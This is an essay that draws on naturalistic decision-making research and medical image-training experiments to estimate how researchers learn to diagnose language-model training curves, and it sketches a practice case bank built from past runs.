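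The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues suggest instead that he noticed that heat, noise and the effect of water no longer went together as they do in a typical house fire. A researcher who distrusts a training run before they can say why may be reacting to a similar mismatch, perhaps a loss that keeps falling normally while the gradient norm behaves in an unfamiliar way.

Once expectations fail, the expert has to work out what is happening. One strategy is to build a story that accounts for all the cues, or to build several and pick the most plausible. Klein found that when experts deliberate, they spend more effort than novices on understanding the situation and less on choosing a response. By analogy, when the loss jumps, a beginner might debate whether to lower the learning rate or restart, while an expert would first ask what caused the jump.

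The interviewers had also expected officers to reason from particular past fires, but found only three examples when they asked about this specifically. In one, an officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had fallen during a fire, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, officers seemed to have merged hundreds of fires into general types. Klein and colleagues suspected that individual cases matter more to people with less experience. If so, a collection of past training runs could help learners even if experienced researchers can't say which runs taught them what they know.

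### What the interviews can recover

Klein's group developed its interview technique into the critical decision method, which *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes in detail. The method concentrates on unusual incidents in which experience made the difference, because experts handle routine cases too automatically to explain them and are no longer experts in a completely new situation.

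The expert first tells the whole story with few interruptions. The interviewer then builds a timeline and goes through it, looking for moments when the expert's understanding changed or another action was possible. At each one, the interviewer asks what the expert saw and expected, what the goal was, and what information was missing. Some of the most useful questions are hypothetical, such as what would have happened without the action, or how a less experienced person might have gone wrong. In the fireground study, an interview took about two hours, and coding one incident took another three to seven hours.

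These interviews can recover knowledge that isn't in the textbooks. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* describes how Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied 22 experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect dangerous infections in infants before blood tests confirmed them. The researchers identified the cues the nurses relied on, including some that had not appeared in the nursing literature.

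But an expert may be wrong about which cues matter. In another chapter of *Decision Making in Action*, Jens Rasmussen summarizes experiments with stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and physicians. Experimenters gave them written cases and fitted a statistical formula to their judgments. The experts had listed up to ten relevant cues, but two or three were usually enough to account for their decisions. They sometimes judged the same case differently the second time and were not good at describing how they made their judgments.

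Rasmussen objects that such experiments remove the context experts rely on. On the job, a physician asks questions and looks for just enough information to choose between treatments, instead of labeling a list of symptoms. This objection is a fair reason not to treat the experiments as a measure of everyday skill, but it doesn't show that people can accurately explain their own judgments in an interview.

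Klein and colleagues asked what officers had seen, heard and thought at a given moment, because a question such as "why did you do that?" invites people to invent a reason. They also asked first about rules and comparisons between options, and turned to other explanations only when the officers rejected these. These precautions make it unlikely that the interviewers simply led the officers to describe recognition. The method is mainly meant to uncover the knowledge behind recognition-based decisions, but Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that critical cues were particularly hard to obtain for those decisions.

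The interviews' reliance on memory is another problem. Eleven of the 32 incidents had happened in the previous three months, but four were more than five years old. The officers also knew how each incident had ended, which could have made the early warning signs seem clearer than they were. Because the interviewers sought out memorable, challenging incidents, the sample doesn't show how often officers' suspicions were false alarms.

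The study did not measure whether the decisions were correct, although the interviewers noticed some errors. Klein later defended treating experts' strategies as the standard, arguing that many real tasks have no right answer. This defense is weaker for training runs, because a prediction that a loss spike will recover within 100 steps is either right or wrong.

The coding left room for judgment. The first study did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way, though a later check found agreement of 87 to 94%. *Critical Decision Method data analysis* (Wong, 2003) notes that the two main publications on the method give little guidance on how to analyze the interviews, and proposes a more systematic procedure. The fireground study is therefore good evidence that experienced people often act without knowingly comparing options. It is much weaker evidence about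 which cues they use, and it does not show how often they are right.

### Reading graphs and finding faults

A fire commander can see, hear and feel the fire, while a researcher watches a training run through plots. In *Professionals Read Graphs*, Roth and Bowen argue that scientists, who read graphs all the time, do not have a general skill that they can apply to any graph. They use two case studies from a larger study of scientists, in which some tasks involved data from outside the scientists' own fields. How well scientists interpreted a graph depended on their familiarity with the phenomenon behind it.

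Two cases are enough to illustrate such a pattern but not to measure its size. General skill with graphs evidently matters too. In *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, Peebles and Ali (2015) tested experienced graph users on bar and line graphs of the same type of data and concluded that this skill reduces the effect of the graph's format.

The findings are compatible, because reading a plot and knowing what it means are different tasks. A physicist who has never trained a model can see that a loss curve has jumped, but won't know that a jump can be normal when the training data changes. General practice with statistical plots is therefore unlikely to replace experience with training runs. A researcher who moves from language models to reinforcement learning may also need to relearn what familiar curve shapes mean.

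Studies of equipment repair come closer to debugging. Researchers who analyzed how US Navy technicians looked for electronic faults in the 1960s called the technicians unsystematic, because they made many measurements whose results they could have deduced from what they already knew. Rasmussen considers this criticism unfair. In his own research, expert troubleshooters had several strategies and chose between them according to the risk and time involved. They took fewer measurements when measuring was risky, for example when it could shut down a live control system. Otherwise, they took whatever measurements helped them finish quickly.

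Opening another training plot takes a few seconds, so it makes sense to look at several that partly overlap. An experiment that occupies thousands of processors for a day needs more thought beforehand. An interviewer who sees a researcher click through a dozen panels shouldn't assume the researcher lacks a method.

### A decision to stop a training run

The model and the interview method could apply to a training run. Suppose an engineer is watching a language model that is due to train for 200,000 steps at a constant learning rate until the final decay. The loss has been close to 2.30 for some time and rarely moves more than 0.02 from one step to the next. At step 81,000 it jumps to 2.60.

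The engineer has seen many such jumps and recognizes a narrow spike. She wants to keep the run going, and she usually waits. She expects the loss to return to about 2.30 within 100 steps, and she watches how long it stays up.

After 300 steps the loss has come down only to 2.42 and is rising again. The program normally clips the gradient on one step in 100 but is now clipping it on one in three. She no longer thinks this is a narrow spike and considers three explanations: the run may have reached harder text, a bad batch may have damaged the weights, or an instability may have been building for some time.

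The validation loss, which is always measured on the same text, has also risen, and harder training text alone would not explain that. She then opens a plot of the raw scores in the model's last layer and finds that they have been growing since step 70,000. This points to a slow instability, possibly the rounding problem that Chen and colleagues described.

She would usually respond to a wide spike by going back to the latest checkpoint, at step 80,000, and skipping the next batches of data. When she imagines doing this, she sees that the run would probably fail again, because the scores were already too large at step 80,000. She changes the plan, stops the run and restarts it from step 68,000 with 32-bit numbers in the last layer. This loses about 13,000 steps of training.

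An engineer telling this story later might say only that the spike "looked wrong" and that she went back to an earlier checkpoint. The interviewer would try to recover what she left out by asking how long she expected the spike to last, what the loss would have had to do for her to leave the run alone, and what she thought was happening before she saw the validation loss. The most revealing question may be why she opened the plot of raw scores, since a beginner might not have known it was relevant.

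The interviewer would also ask what a less experienced colleague would have done. Perhaps the colleague would have restarted from step 80,000 with a lower learning rate, which might have hidden the rounding problem for a while. A teacher can use the answer to compare a spike that requires skipping data with a similar one that requires going back much further.

Interviewers could check this account better than Klein could check the firefighters' stories. The program recorded the measurements at every step, so the interviewers could show the engineer the dashboard as it stood at step 81,300, with later steps hidden. They could then ask her, and other engineers who did not know the outcome, to predict the next 1,000 steps. If the team could spare the computing time, it could also continue a copy of the run from step 80,000, skip the suspect batches as she had first planned, and see whether the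 loss rises again.

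## Training experiments: how many examples it takes and how long the skill lasts

Training experiments can measure how many examples people need to see before they can recognize a pattern. Interviews can reveal what an experienced engineer noticed in a failing run, but not how many runs she had to see before she could notice it. In a training experiment, researchers give beginners a long series of cases with known answers, record every response, and plot accuracy against the number of cases seen. Nearly all the useful experiments come from medicine, where hospitals keep large archives of images and have good reason to care how quickly students learn to read them.

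### Ankle X-rays and heart traces

In one such experiment, pediatric residents at two hospitals worked through a set of 234 X-rays of children's ankles. For each case, they read a short clinical summary, looked at three views, decided whether the ankle was normal, and marked the location of any abnormality. They saw the radiologist's report immediately afterward. Eighteen residents, 56% of those eligible, finished the set.

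For about the first 20 cases, their scores showed no clear trend. They learned fastest between cases 21 and 50, when their sensitivity (the share of abnormal ankles they caught) rose from 0.50 to 0.54. After that they learned more slowly, reaching a sensitivity of 0.60 by the end.

These figures understate the improvement because each is an average over all the cases up to that point. If abnormal ankles came up at an even rate, the residents caught about 50% of them in the first 20 cases, 57% in the next 30 and 62% in the last 184. Even with immediate feedback, they still missed almost four in ten in those last 184 cases. The confidence intervals at cases 21 and 50 overlap almost completely, so it is unclear when the residents improved fastest. A later analysis of the same residents' accuracy found that the fastest learning could have come anywhere in the first 100 cases.

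Accuracy leveled off after about 150 cases, while the time per case was still falling at the end. This fits Kellman's distinction between discovering what to look for and becoming fluent at it. The residents' confidence started fairly high, dropped, and then recovered. Individuals varied widely, with some starting quickly and fading and others stalling early. A team that assigns everyone the same number of practice cases will stop some people too soon and waste the time of others.

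In *Quantifying the medical student learning curve for ECG rhythm strip interpretation*, Waechter, Reading and colleagues studied how students learn to read rhythm strips, lines that trace the heart's electrical activity over several seconds. This task looks more like reading a loss curve, since both the overall pattern and brief irregularities matter. The 314 participants, all first-year medical students at two Canadian universities, completed 18,466 practice cases, or 59 each on average.

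The students practiced online in modules of 14 strips, one showing a normal rhythm and one for each of 13 abnormal rhythms. Before naming the rhythm, they answered eight questions about the strip's features. If they named the wrong one, the program displayed the criteria for the correct diagnosis beside those for their answer and highlighted the differences.

For the students at Calgary, whose exam used strips they had never seen, the researchers fitted this curve:

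accuracy = 88 · exp(−0.51 · exp(−0.47M))

Here M is the number of modules completed and accuracy is a percentage. Each module multiplies the inner exponential by exp(−0.47), or about 0.63. As M grows, that term shrinks toward zero and accuracy approaches a ceiling of 88%.

To find the practice needed for a score of 75%, start with ln(88/75) = 0.160 and divide by 0.51, which gives 0.313. Then exp(−0.47M) = 0.313, so M is about 2.47 modules, or roughly 34 strips. A second fitted curve, 671M/(12.1 + M), gives the practice time in minutes, a little under two hours in this case. The same calculation for other scores gives:

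| Exam score | Modules | Strips | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.7 | 24 | 1.4 hours |
| 75% | 2.5 | 34 | 1.9 hours |
| 80% | 3.6 | 50 | 2.5 hours |
| 85% | 5.7 | 80 | 3.6 hours |

Going from 75% to 85% takes more strips than getting to 75% in the first place.

Learning the skill took more than the 34 strips. The curve predicts a score of 53% with no practice, while guessing among 14 answers would yield 7%. The students had already attended seven hours of lectures on the subject, which probably account for much of the difference.

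The study was also observational. Students chose how much to practice beyond one required module, and those who did ten or more may have been more diligent in other ways. The collection held only 42 different strips, so anyone who went past three modules was repeating strips, which may partly explain why the curve flattens at 88%.

A small randomized trial provides some evidence that practice itself helps. *A pragmatic randomised controlled trial of SAFMEDS to produce fluency* compared 13 people who drilled with flashcards of heart traces, in one-minute bursts over eight weeks, with 14 who had only the usual teaching. The drills produced a large improvement.

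A score of 75% on rhythm strips also reflects an easier task than reading a full electrocardiogram. The students in Calgary had learned to pick one of 14 answers for a single trace, while a full electrocardiogram has 12 traces and often shows several problems at once. *EYE-ECG* cites a 2020 meta-analysis of 78 studies, which found an average accuracy on electrocardiograms in general of 42% for medical students and 75% for cardiologists.

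### A few examples or a thousand

Thirty-four strips amount to fewer than three examples of each rhythm. Other tasks need hundreds of examples to teach a single distinction.

In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues trained students with no medical background to decide whether a hip was broken. Depending on the experiment, the students viewed between 200 and 1,280 X-rays, half of which showed a fracture. After a mistake, they saw the image again with arrows pointing to any fracture. Students tested before the training averaged 56%, barely better than guessing.

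The average student had not caught up with radiology residents after 1,280 views, but the five best students in the longest training overtook certified radiologists. The researchers estimated by interpolation that top students would match residents after 1,037 images and certified radiologists after 1,121, which is less than an hour of practice.

The comparison favors the students, because it compares the best five in a group with the average of five radiologists. The researchers guarded against luck by choosing the five on one half of the test and scoring them on the other half. They also argued that radiologists are a selected group too. Still, the students had learned only to tell whether the bone in a hip X-ray was broken, and a radiologist reading the same image has to consider much more.

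In both the hip and heart experiments, one to two hours of practice produced a useful level of skill, although the number of cases differed greatly. Students spent more than three minutes on each rhythm strip, answering ten questions and reading the explanation, but less than three seconds on each hip. Anyone planning a course on training curves might therefore do better to set a number of practice hours than a number of plots.

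Even shorter training can help. Kellman's group developed web-based programs called perceptual and adaptive learning modules. Waite and colleagues explain that these programs teach people to classify images without relying on explicit instruction, and adjust to each learner's performance. In an experiment by Krasne, Kellman and others, medical students sorted 261 microscope images of skin into normal and diseased. The median student took 15 minutes, and accuracy rose by about 13%. In another experiment, undergraduates judged 100 images for melanoma, and their false alarm rate on new images fell by 19%.

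Sowden, Davies and Roling had people search 60 mammograms for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, three times a day for several days. They got 17% better at locating the clusters, but the experimenters never tested them on new images, so the learning may have been specific to those 60 mammograms, as Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*. Even swapping light and dark made people do worse than on the last day of training, though still better than on the first.

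Sha and colleagues did test novices on new images, using a harder task. On each of four days, 60 novices saw 180 pairs of chest X-rays, picked the one with a tumor and clicked on where they thought it was. At the start they could not tell X-rays with tumors from normal ones, so their sensitivity index, d′, was zero. By the end, their d′ on new images was about 0.8. An unbiased person with that score would be right about 65% of the time.

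After four days of practice, the novices still could not tell images with the least visible tumors from normal ones. They reported a tumor in 41% of the new images that contained such a tumor and in 41% of the normal images. When the tumors were the most obvious, they reported one in 66% of the new images.

Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, found a similar limit with ultrasound images of the liver. Ninety novices rated the amount of fat in each liver on a seven-point scale, with feedback on 400 practice trials in four sessions. Their average error in the last 20 trials of each session fell from 1.36 points in the first session to 1.16, 1.11 and 1.07 in the later ones, but the differences among the last three were not statistically significant. After training, the novices' average error was still almost half a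 point larger than the experts'.

In an experiment by Johnston and others, people learning to recognize appendicitis in CT slices improved substantially throughout training. Marris and colleagues contrast this with their own result, in which learning flattened early, and suspect that grading livers was too difficult for this kind of practice.

Across these experiments, how easy the sign is to see seems to matter more than the number of categories. Some features of a loss curve, such as the faster improvement when the learning rate starts to fall, are as plain as an abnormal heart rhythm. A learner may need only an explanation and a handful of examples to recognize them. A slow instability that barely affects the loss may be more like the faintest tumors, and hundreds more loss curves might not help anyone see it.

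### Repeating the same cases

Medical images with verified answers are scarce, and so are records of training runs whose cause of failure is known, so it helps that practice cases can be reused. In the hip experiments, students who saw 320 images twice did as well on new ones as students who saw 640 images once. Sha and colleagues found that people who trained on 30 pairs of chest X-rays did as well on new images as people who trained on 60 pairs shown half as often.

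However, novices who saw the same X-rays repeatedly also memorized incidental features of them, perhaps a slightly darker rib cage. When the experimenters removed the tumor from some of the X-rays after training, the novices could still tell which ones came from cancer patients if they had practiced on those images, but not if the images were new. Someone practicing on training runs could similarly remember that the plot with the odd vertical axis was the one that diverged, and only a test on unfamiliar runs can rule this out.

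The same experiments tested how much of the image people needed. A square just large enough to hold the tumor was of little use, but one twice as wide, which included some surrounding tissue, was enough for them to detect tumors in new images. The contrast between the tumor and the neighboring tissue seems to have been the main signal. An exercise on loss spikes should likewise show a stretch of the curve on either side of the spike.

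### What feedback has to contain

How much feedback people need depends on what they are looking for. In *Visual perceptual learning of mammographic lesions* (Frank, 2020), 72 college-age volunteers learned to detect either calcium deposits or architectural distortions, in which the tissue has an abnormal structure but there may be no distinct lump. After each response, some volunteers got no feedback, some were told whether they were right, and others were also shown where the lesion was.

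People got better at spotting calcium deposits when they were told only whether their answers were right or wrong. They improved on the more complex distortions only if they were also shown where the lesion was. Without feedback, people didn't improve on either type of lesion. Six months later, only those who had seen the locations during training retained their skill with either type. Each condition had just 12 volunteers, so the experiment could have missed small improvements in the other groups.

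People who practice without correction can learn to notice more without learning what to ignore. *How massed practice improves visual expertise in reading panoramic radiographs* (Richter, Scheiter and colleagues, 2020) tested dental students before and after a course in which teams of three wrote reports on 100 X-rays in a week. Afterwards, the teacher discussed only two of the 100 with each student.

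On ten test images, the students found about two of the 17 abnormalities near the edges, where dentists rarely see them, before the course and about eight after it. The number of healthy spots near the edges that they marked as abnormal also rose, from one to six, so a mark there was slightly less likely to be correct than before. The students had also attended lectures during the semester, and there was no comparison group, so the week of practice may not fully explain either change.

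Once people have learned the basics, however, exposure without feedback can still help. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues had to shorten their final test, which gave no feedback, from 180 images to 80 because students kept improving during it.

Detailed feedback on a training run would identify the step where the trouble began, mark it on the curve, and show the other plots that confirmed the cause. Learners should then look at the original dashboard again. *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, a study of human learners, reports better results when people could re-examine a mammogram after receiving the answer and additional diagnostic information.

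Such feedback doesn't have to take much of an expert's time. The rhythm-strip program generated its explanations automatically and let students email an instructor. Students sent 51 questions, about one for every 360 cases.

### Healthy cases and failures

Most training runs a researcher looks at will be healthy for most of their length, but a teacher's collection of examples is likely to consist of memorable failures. Radiology teachers choose examples in the same way, and *Chest X-ray evaluation training* (van Geel, Kok and colleagues, 2019) tested how this affects students.

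In one experiment, 103 medical students practiced on 20 chest X-rays. For some students 30% of the images were normal, and for others 70%. Everyone then took the same test, with 60% normal images. Students who had practiced mostly on abnormal images caught 97% of the abnormal ones in the test but also called 44% of the normal ones abnormal. Students who had practiced mostly on normal images caught 89% of the abnormal ones and called about 30% of the normal ones abnormal.

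Students in both groups named the right disease about half the time, with no measurable difference between the groups. The mix mainly changed how readily they called something abnormal. Van Geel and colleagues cite an earlier trial that found the same trade-off in emergency residents, who had some experience reading X-rays.

The consequences of these error rates depend on how common failures are. Suppose two people with these rates each review 1,000 training runs, 50 of which are failing. The one who practiced mostly on failures would miss one or two of the bad runs and raise more than 400 false alarms. The one who practiced mostly on healthy runs would miss about five and raise about 290. The first person is the better monitor if each missed failure wastes a month on thousands of processors, but the second may be better if each false alarm means that someone pauses a healthy run.

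Normal cases can also be hard to read. In *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*, Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016) gave the 234 ankle X-rays to 130 people, from medical students to radiologists. They were right about 76% of the normal ankles and 52% of the abnormal ones. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because on abnormal cases people also had to mark the right place to be counted correct. But some normal ankles were among the most difficult images, especially those of younger children and those with an extra center of bone growth that had not yet fused.

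Boutis and colleagues recommend more normal cases for beginners, and fewer but harder normal cases for people with experience. They also cite evidence that the best mix for practice is 50 to 70% abnormal cases, well above the rate in most clinics. For training runs, the harder normal cases would include harmless spikes, a jump in loss after a change of data, and the roughness that comes with a smaller batch. A beginner who has never seen these in a normal run is likely to mistake them for failures.

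*What works in radiology education for medical students*, a systematic review, notes that after one online course students were worse at recognizing normal images than abnormal ones, and that comparing normal images with diseased ones could correct this. The order of practice seems to matter less. *Online self‐study of chest X‐rays shows no difference*, by Shah, Sibbald and colleagues, compared practicing one type of case at a time with practicing a mixture, and found that neither worked better.

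Giving beginners only difficult cases is a mistake. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues expected difficult cases to speed up learning, because artificial neural networks generally learn faster from hard examples. They selected 62 hip X-rays that earlier students had often misread and showed each one to new students four times. These students did worse on the final test than those who had seen 200 randomly chosen images once. The hard set had far fewer distinct images, which may have contributed, although repetition did no harm in the other hip experiments.

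The mix of normal and abnormal examples affects test scores as well as practice. In *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes* (Hardy, Flintham and Snaith, 2016), radiographers had a sensitivity of 87% on a test with an artificially high share of abnormal images, but only 79% on one that matched a normal clinical workload. A researcher who spots nine out of ten failures in a quiz where most curves are failures will probably do worse on a real dashboard.

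Van Geel and colleagues also had students watch a 23-minute lecture either before or after practicing. Those who watched it first were six to eight percentage points better at recognizing normal images, and they worked faster in the test. Some educators believe that people learn more deeply if they struggle with problems before getting an explanation. These results don't support that, but the practice was very short, and the researchers suggest that the students may already have known too much to benefit from struggling.

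### How fast the skill fades

Most of these experiments tested people within days or weeks of practice, but *The effect of testing and feedback on the forgetting curves* (2019) followed 106 medical trainees for a year. All of them practiced on 80 elbow X-rays and took a 20-case test. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups.

One group of 42 trainees had no further tests until the end of the year, and by then they had lost 8.1% relative to the others. The other 64 took a 20-case test every two months and showed no significant loss. Some got feedback on one or three of those tests, but they retained no more than those who got none. With only about 20 people in each tested group, the study could have been too small to detect a small benefit of feedback.

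The loss over a year without testing was a modest 8%, and preventing it took five tests before the final one. Those tests totaled 100 cases, more than the 80 in the original training. The trial also can't separate the effect of being tested from the effect of seeing more elbow cases, since the comparison group had neither.

Trainees who started with a higher score, or who improved faster during practice, retained more. A team could use this to decide who needs refresher training soonest. Measuring one person's decline would be harder. For someone who reads 75% of cases correctly, a 20-case test has a standard error of almost ten percentage points, so it could not reliably detect a real loss of 8%. Reducing the standard error to four points takes about 100 cases.

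Some perceptual skills fade much faster. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) trained 15 people in nine sessions to judge whether a mammogram was abnormal, then tested them on images shown for half a second. The feedback gave only the image's category. Some of the abnormal mammograms had no visible lesion, because they showed the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other breast or were taken before the cancer became visible.

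Nine people improved steadily enough during training for the researchers to call them learners, and they got better even at the mammograms with no visible lesion. But they retained little of the improvement a week later. Because the researchers selected these nine for their progress, the results are better evidence of what some people can learn than of how most people would do.

The results may differ from those of the elbow trial because the two studies tested different kinds of skill. The medical trainees had time to look for signs they could name, while Raat's volunteers had to rely on an overall impression that no one had explained to them. If curve reading divides the same way, a researcher who takes a few months off might still know how to diagnose a spike but be slower to sense that something is wrong with a dashboard.

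### Practicing on training runs

The medical results depend on having correct answers. In the hip experiments, surgery had confirmed every fracture. Correct answers for forecasting are easy to get, because the log of a finished run records whether the loss recovered. The cause of a failure is harder to establish, but a team can create cases with a known cause by training small models and deliberately adding a fault, such as a corrupted batch, too high a learning rate or 16-bit numbers in the last layer. These failures may look cleaner than natural ones, and those of a small model may not resemble those of a large one, so the collection should include some real failures that engineers have investigated.

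No objective measure exists for the liver images, so Marris and colleagues used the average rating of five experts as the correct answer. They discarded 119 of the 505 cases because at least one expert was more than a point away from that average. As a result, their novices never practiced on the cases that divided the experts. Histograms of gradients would pose the same problem, because competent practitioners disagree about them. Novices trained on a collection based on consensus would also learn any mistake that most experts share.

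Training curves change with the optimizer, the schedule and the data, whereas a broken hip will look much the same in ten years. If a team tests its researchers every two months, it can use the tests to introduce runs from its latest models and retire obsolete ones. A researcher's score may then fall because the runs have changed, not because they have forgotten anything, so each test should also include some older types of run.

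People who already read curves for a living would probably gain less from practice than the students did. When physicians worked through ankle X-rays with immediate feedback, the trainees improved steadily, while the emergency physicians and radiologists started at a higher level and stayed there. For experienced researchers, a collection of past runs may be more useful as a test, or as an introduction to an unfamiliar type of training, than as general practice.

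A medical student also sees the whole trace before answering, but an engineer has to decide while the run is still going, so practice runs should stop where the engineer would have to decide. As with the rhythm strips, the learner could first answer a few questions about the curve, such as how wide the spike is, how the learning rate was changing, and whether the validation loss also rose.

Getting people to practice may be as hard as building the collection. In earlier years at Calgary, when rhythm-strip practice was optional and untested, students completed an average of six cases, even though their instructors strongly encouraged it. Once the universities required a single module of 14 cases and added an exam, the average rose to 59. After only six cases, the pediatric residents' scores were still noise.

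## How much experts read, and how many runs a researcher sees

Training experiments follow beginners for hours or weeks, but radiologists read images for decades, and their professional bodies have to decide how many cases someone needs before working alone. *Prostate MRI quality improvement* (Dias, Barentsz and colleagues, 2026) lists the figures European specialists have agreed on for prostate scans. A radiologist should read at least 50 to 150 cases under supervision before reporting independently. The threshold for a beginner is about 400 cases, and expert-level performance typically takes more than 1,000. To stay proficient, a radiologist should read more than 150 a year.

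Taken literally, these thresholds allow a radiologist to report alone before qualifying as a beginner. They come from expert consensus, not from an experiment that compared people after 400 and 1,000 cases. A training program has to pick some number, and the judgment of experienced teachers is a reasonable basis for it. But the thresholds aren't evidence that accuracy changes much at 400 cases, or that reading 1,000 scans would make someone an expert if they never learned the biopsy results. Dias and colleagues say expertise also depends on continuous feedback from pathology.

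### Volume and accuracy

In *Early stage of radiological expertise modulates resting-state local coherence*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied 22 medical students who had trained for a month in a hospital's X-ray department. Each read about 767 cases in 26 days, wrote a report on every one and got written feedback from a tutor. Afterwards they scored 0.80 on a test of spotting abnormalities, against 0.53 for 22 people of similar age and education with no experience of X-rays. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for someone guessing.

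The students were clearly better than laypeople, but the researchers report no test from before the training. The comparison group had no medical education, so part of the gap may have existed before the X-ray placement. The tutors' feedback may also have mattered more than the number of cases. Since most of the students had read a similar number of cases, the comparison can't show whether 300 would have been enough.

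Reading volume and skill are also linked in mammography. *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* (Tavakoli Taba, Hossain and colleagues, 2017) cites studies that link performance to years of experience, weekly hours of reading and the number of mammograms read per year. Dong and colleagues cite another study in which radiologists who read 2,500 to 4,000 mammograms a year behaved differently from those who read few.

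Reading more mammograms may well make people better at it, but other explanations are possible. Hospitals may send more cases to radiologists who are already good, and people who find the work hard may move to something else. High-volume readers may also work in places where they find out more often whether they were right.

Tavakoli Taba and colleagues' interviews with 17 breast radiologists show how much feedback can vary. In Australia's screening program, radiologists read large batches alone and can't ask a colleague about a doubtful image. In hospitals they often can, and some attend meetings where pathologists show them tissue slides from their own cases. Two radiologists who read the same number of cases a year may therefore have learned the outcomes of very different numbers of them.

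Years of experience are also a poor predictor of how many mammograms someone reads. Seven of the 17 read fewer than 20 a week, and four read more than 200. Three of the low-volume readers had qualified more than 30 years earlier, while the two most recently qualified people read 51 to 100 a week.

Experience does not guarantee accuracy. Waite and colleagues describe a study of artificial nodules in CT scans that found no significant correlation between experience and detection. At least one first-year resident outperformed a specialist in chest imaging. On a test that Dutch radiology residents take twice a year, scores for interpreting images rose by about 17 percentage points in the first year of training. The gain then halved each year, falling to two points by the end.

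Practice also seems to improve some parts of the skill before others. In a study of collapsed lungs on X-rays, trainees became quicker to look at the abnormality before their diagnoses improved. Consultants were more accurate than senior trainees, although the two groups' eye movements did not differ measurably.

Another study included radiographers, who take X-rays and check their technical quality but do not diagnose. After more than ten years of this work, they moved their eyes much as senior radiologists did, but they were less accurate than radiology residents with less than six years' experience. Likewise, an engineer who has watched dashboards for years to keep the hardware running may open the right panels without being good at predicting which runs will fail. Measuring that skill therefore requires testing people's predictions, not just recording where they look or click.

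Skill at one task may not carry over to a related one. Radiologists who were good at finding possible abnormalities in screening mammograms were only moderately likely to be good at interpreting those abnormalities. Detecting a strange loss curve and classifying its cause may be similarly separate skills, so a count of the runs a researcher has seen should distinguish between practice at each.

### The arithmetic for training runs

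No professional body counts how many training runs a researcher has seen, but the length of the runs limits the number. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a three-billion-weight language model that trained for 24 days on 384 processors. Someone who watched such runs back to back would see about 15 a year, a tenth of what the prostate specialists recommend just to stay proficient. Seeing 150 runs would take ten years, and seeing 1,000 would take 66.

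Researchers can see more runs when the runs are short. To choose its mix of training data, Hugging Face first trained models of the same size as the final one on 50 to 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 11.2 trillion used in the main run. At the main run's speed, training on 100 billion tokens takes about five hours.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 682 public training runs to test forecasts. The 271 runs with a recorded training time averaged 12.7 hours. They also trained 72 small models, each with 124 million weights and on about 65.5 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, or 4.9 × 10¹⁶ operations for one of these models. A processor that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about four minutes.

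| Type of run | Length | Runs per year, back to back | Time to see 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, main run | 24 days | 15 | 66 years |
| Public runs with a recorded time | 12.7 hours | 690 | 17 months |
| SmolLM3, test run on 100 billion tokens | 5.1 hours | 1,700 | 7 months |
| Small model with 124 million weights | 4 minutes | 130,000 | 3 days |

These figures assume that runs happen one after another, around the clock. Real teams train several models at once, and researchers also see their colleagues' runs. But computing time is limited, and 1,000 of the five-hour runs would use as many tokens as training SmolLM3 nine times.

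The radiologists' thresholds may not apply to training curves, and the training experiments showed that the number of cases people need varies widely between tasks. Still, watching 1,000 month-long runs one after another would take longer than a career. People who are good at reading such runs have probably learned mostly from shorter runs, other people's records or an understanding of how training works.

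Short runs can't entirely replace long ones. A researcher would learn a lot about learning rates from thousands of four-minute runs, but little about instabilities that take weeks to build up or about changes to the data late in training.

Nearly all the time in the table is spent waiting for runs to finish. Studying the log of a finished run takes perhaps three minutes, whether the run lasted four minutes or 24 days. At that pace, a person could study 1,000 logs in 50 hours.

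### What counts as one exposure

During a month-long run, a researcher can make many short-term predictions and check them. The loss may spike dozens of times, and each time the researcher can guess whether it will recover and soon find out. At each checkpoint, they can predict the next evaluation score. But the whole run gives them only one example of how runs of that type turn out.

Spikes from the same run also resemble each other, because they share an optimizer, a model and a data mixture. For estimating an average, m observations from one cluster that have a correlation of ρ with each other contain about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, 20 spikes from one run are worth 20 / 10.5, or about two spikes from separate runs. With ρ at 0.2, they are worth about four. People don't learn by estimating averages, so the formula is only a rough guide, but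 it explains why someone who has watched one troubled run for a month may have less general experience than you would expect from the number of spikes.

The number of possible comparisons between runs grows even faster. Zhao and colleagues organized their 72 small models into six groups of 12, and varied the learning rate, schedule and code within each group. Each group has 66 pairs of runs, but only 24 of them differ in a single setting and so isolate its effect.

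Some pairs have no useful answer, and anyone who learns from them is partly learning from noise. The final losses of runs that differed only in their random starting point had a standard deviation of 0.006, so the researchers scored only the 129 of 144 pairs whose final losses differed by more than that.

A record of practice should probably count the predictions that someone made before seeing the outcome and then checked. It should also show how many different runs and projects the predictions came from, and count failed runs separately because most runs are healthy.

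### Building a case bank

A case bank is a collection of past cases with known outcomes, and public logs could supply many such cases. Zhao and colleagues found 19,650 run identities in public experiment trackers, the services where researchers record their runs, though this count includes failed lookups and entries without a usable curve. They also extracted logs from 4,503 model repositories and took 1,516 logs from an archive of attempts to train a small model as fast as possible.

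The researchers started with 17,805 records and ended up with 1,793 distinct runs for training forecasting programs. More than 11,000 records failed the first check, which tested whether they suited the task. The researchers also removed duplicates, poor-quality curves and runs too closely related to the test set. A case bank for people would need similar filters.

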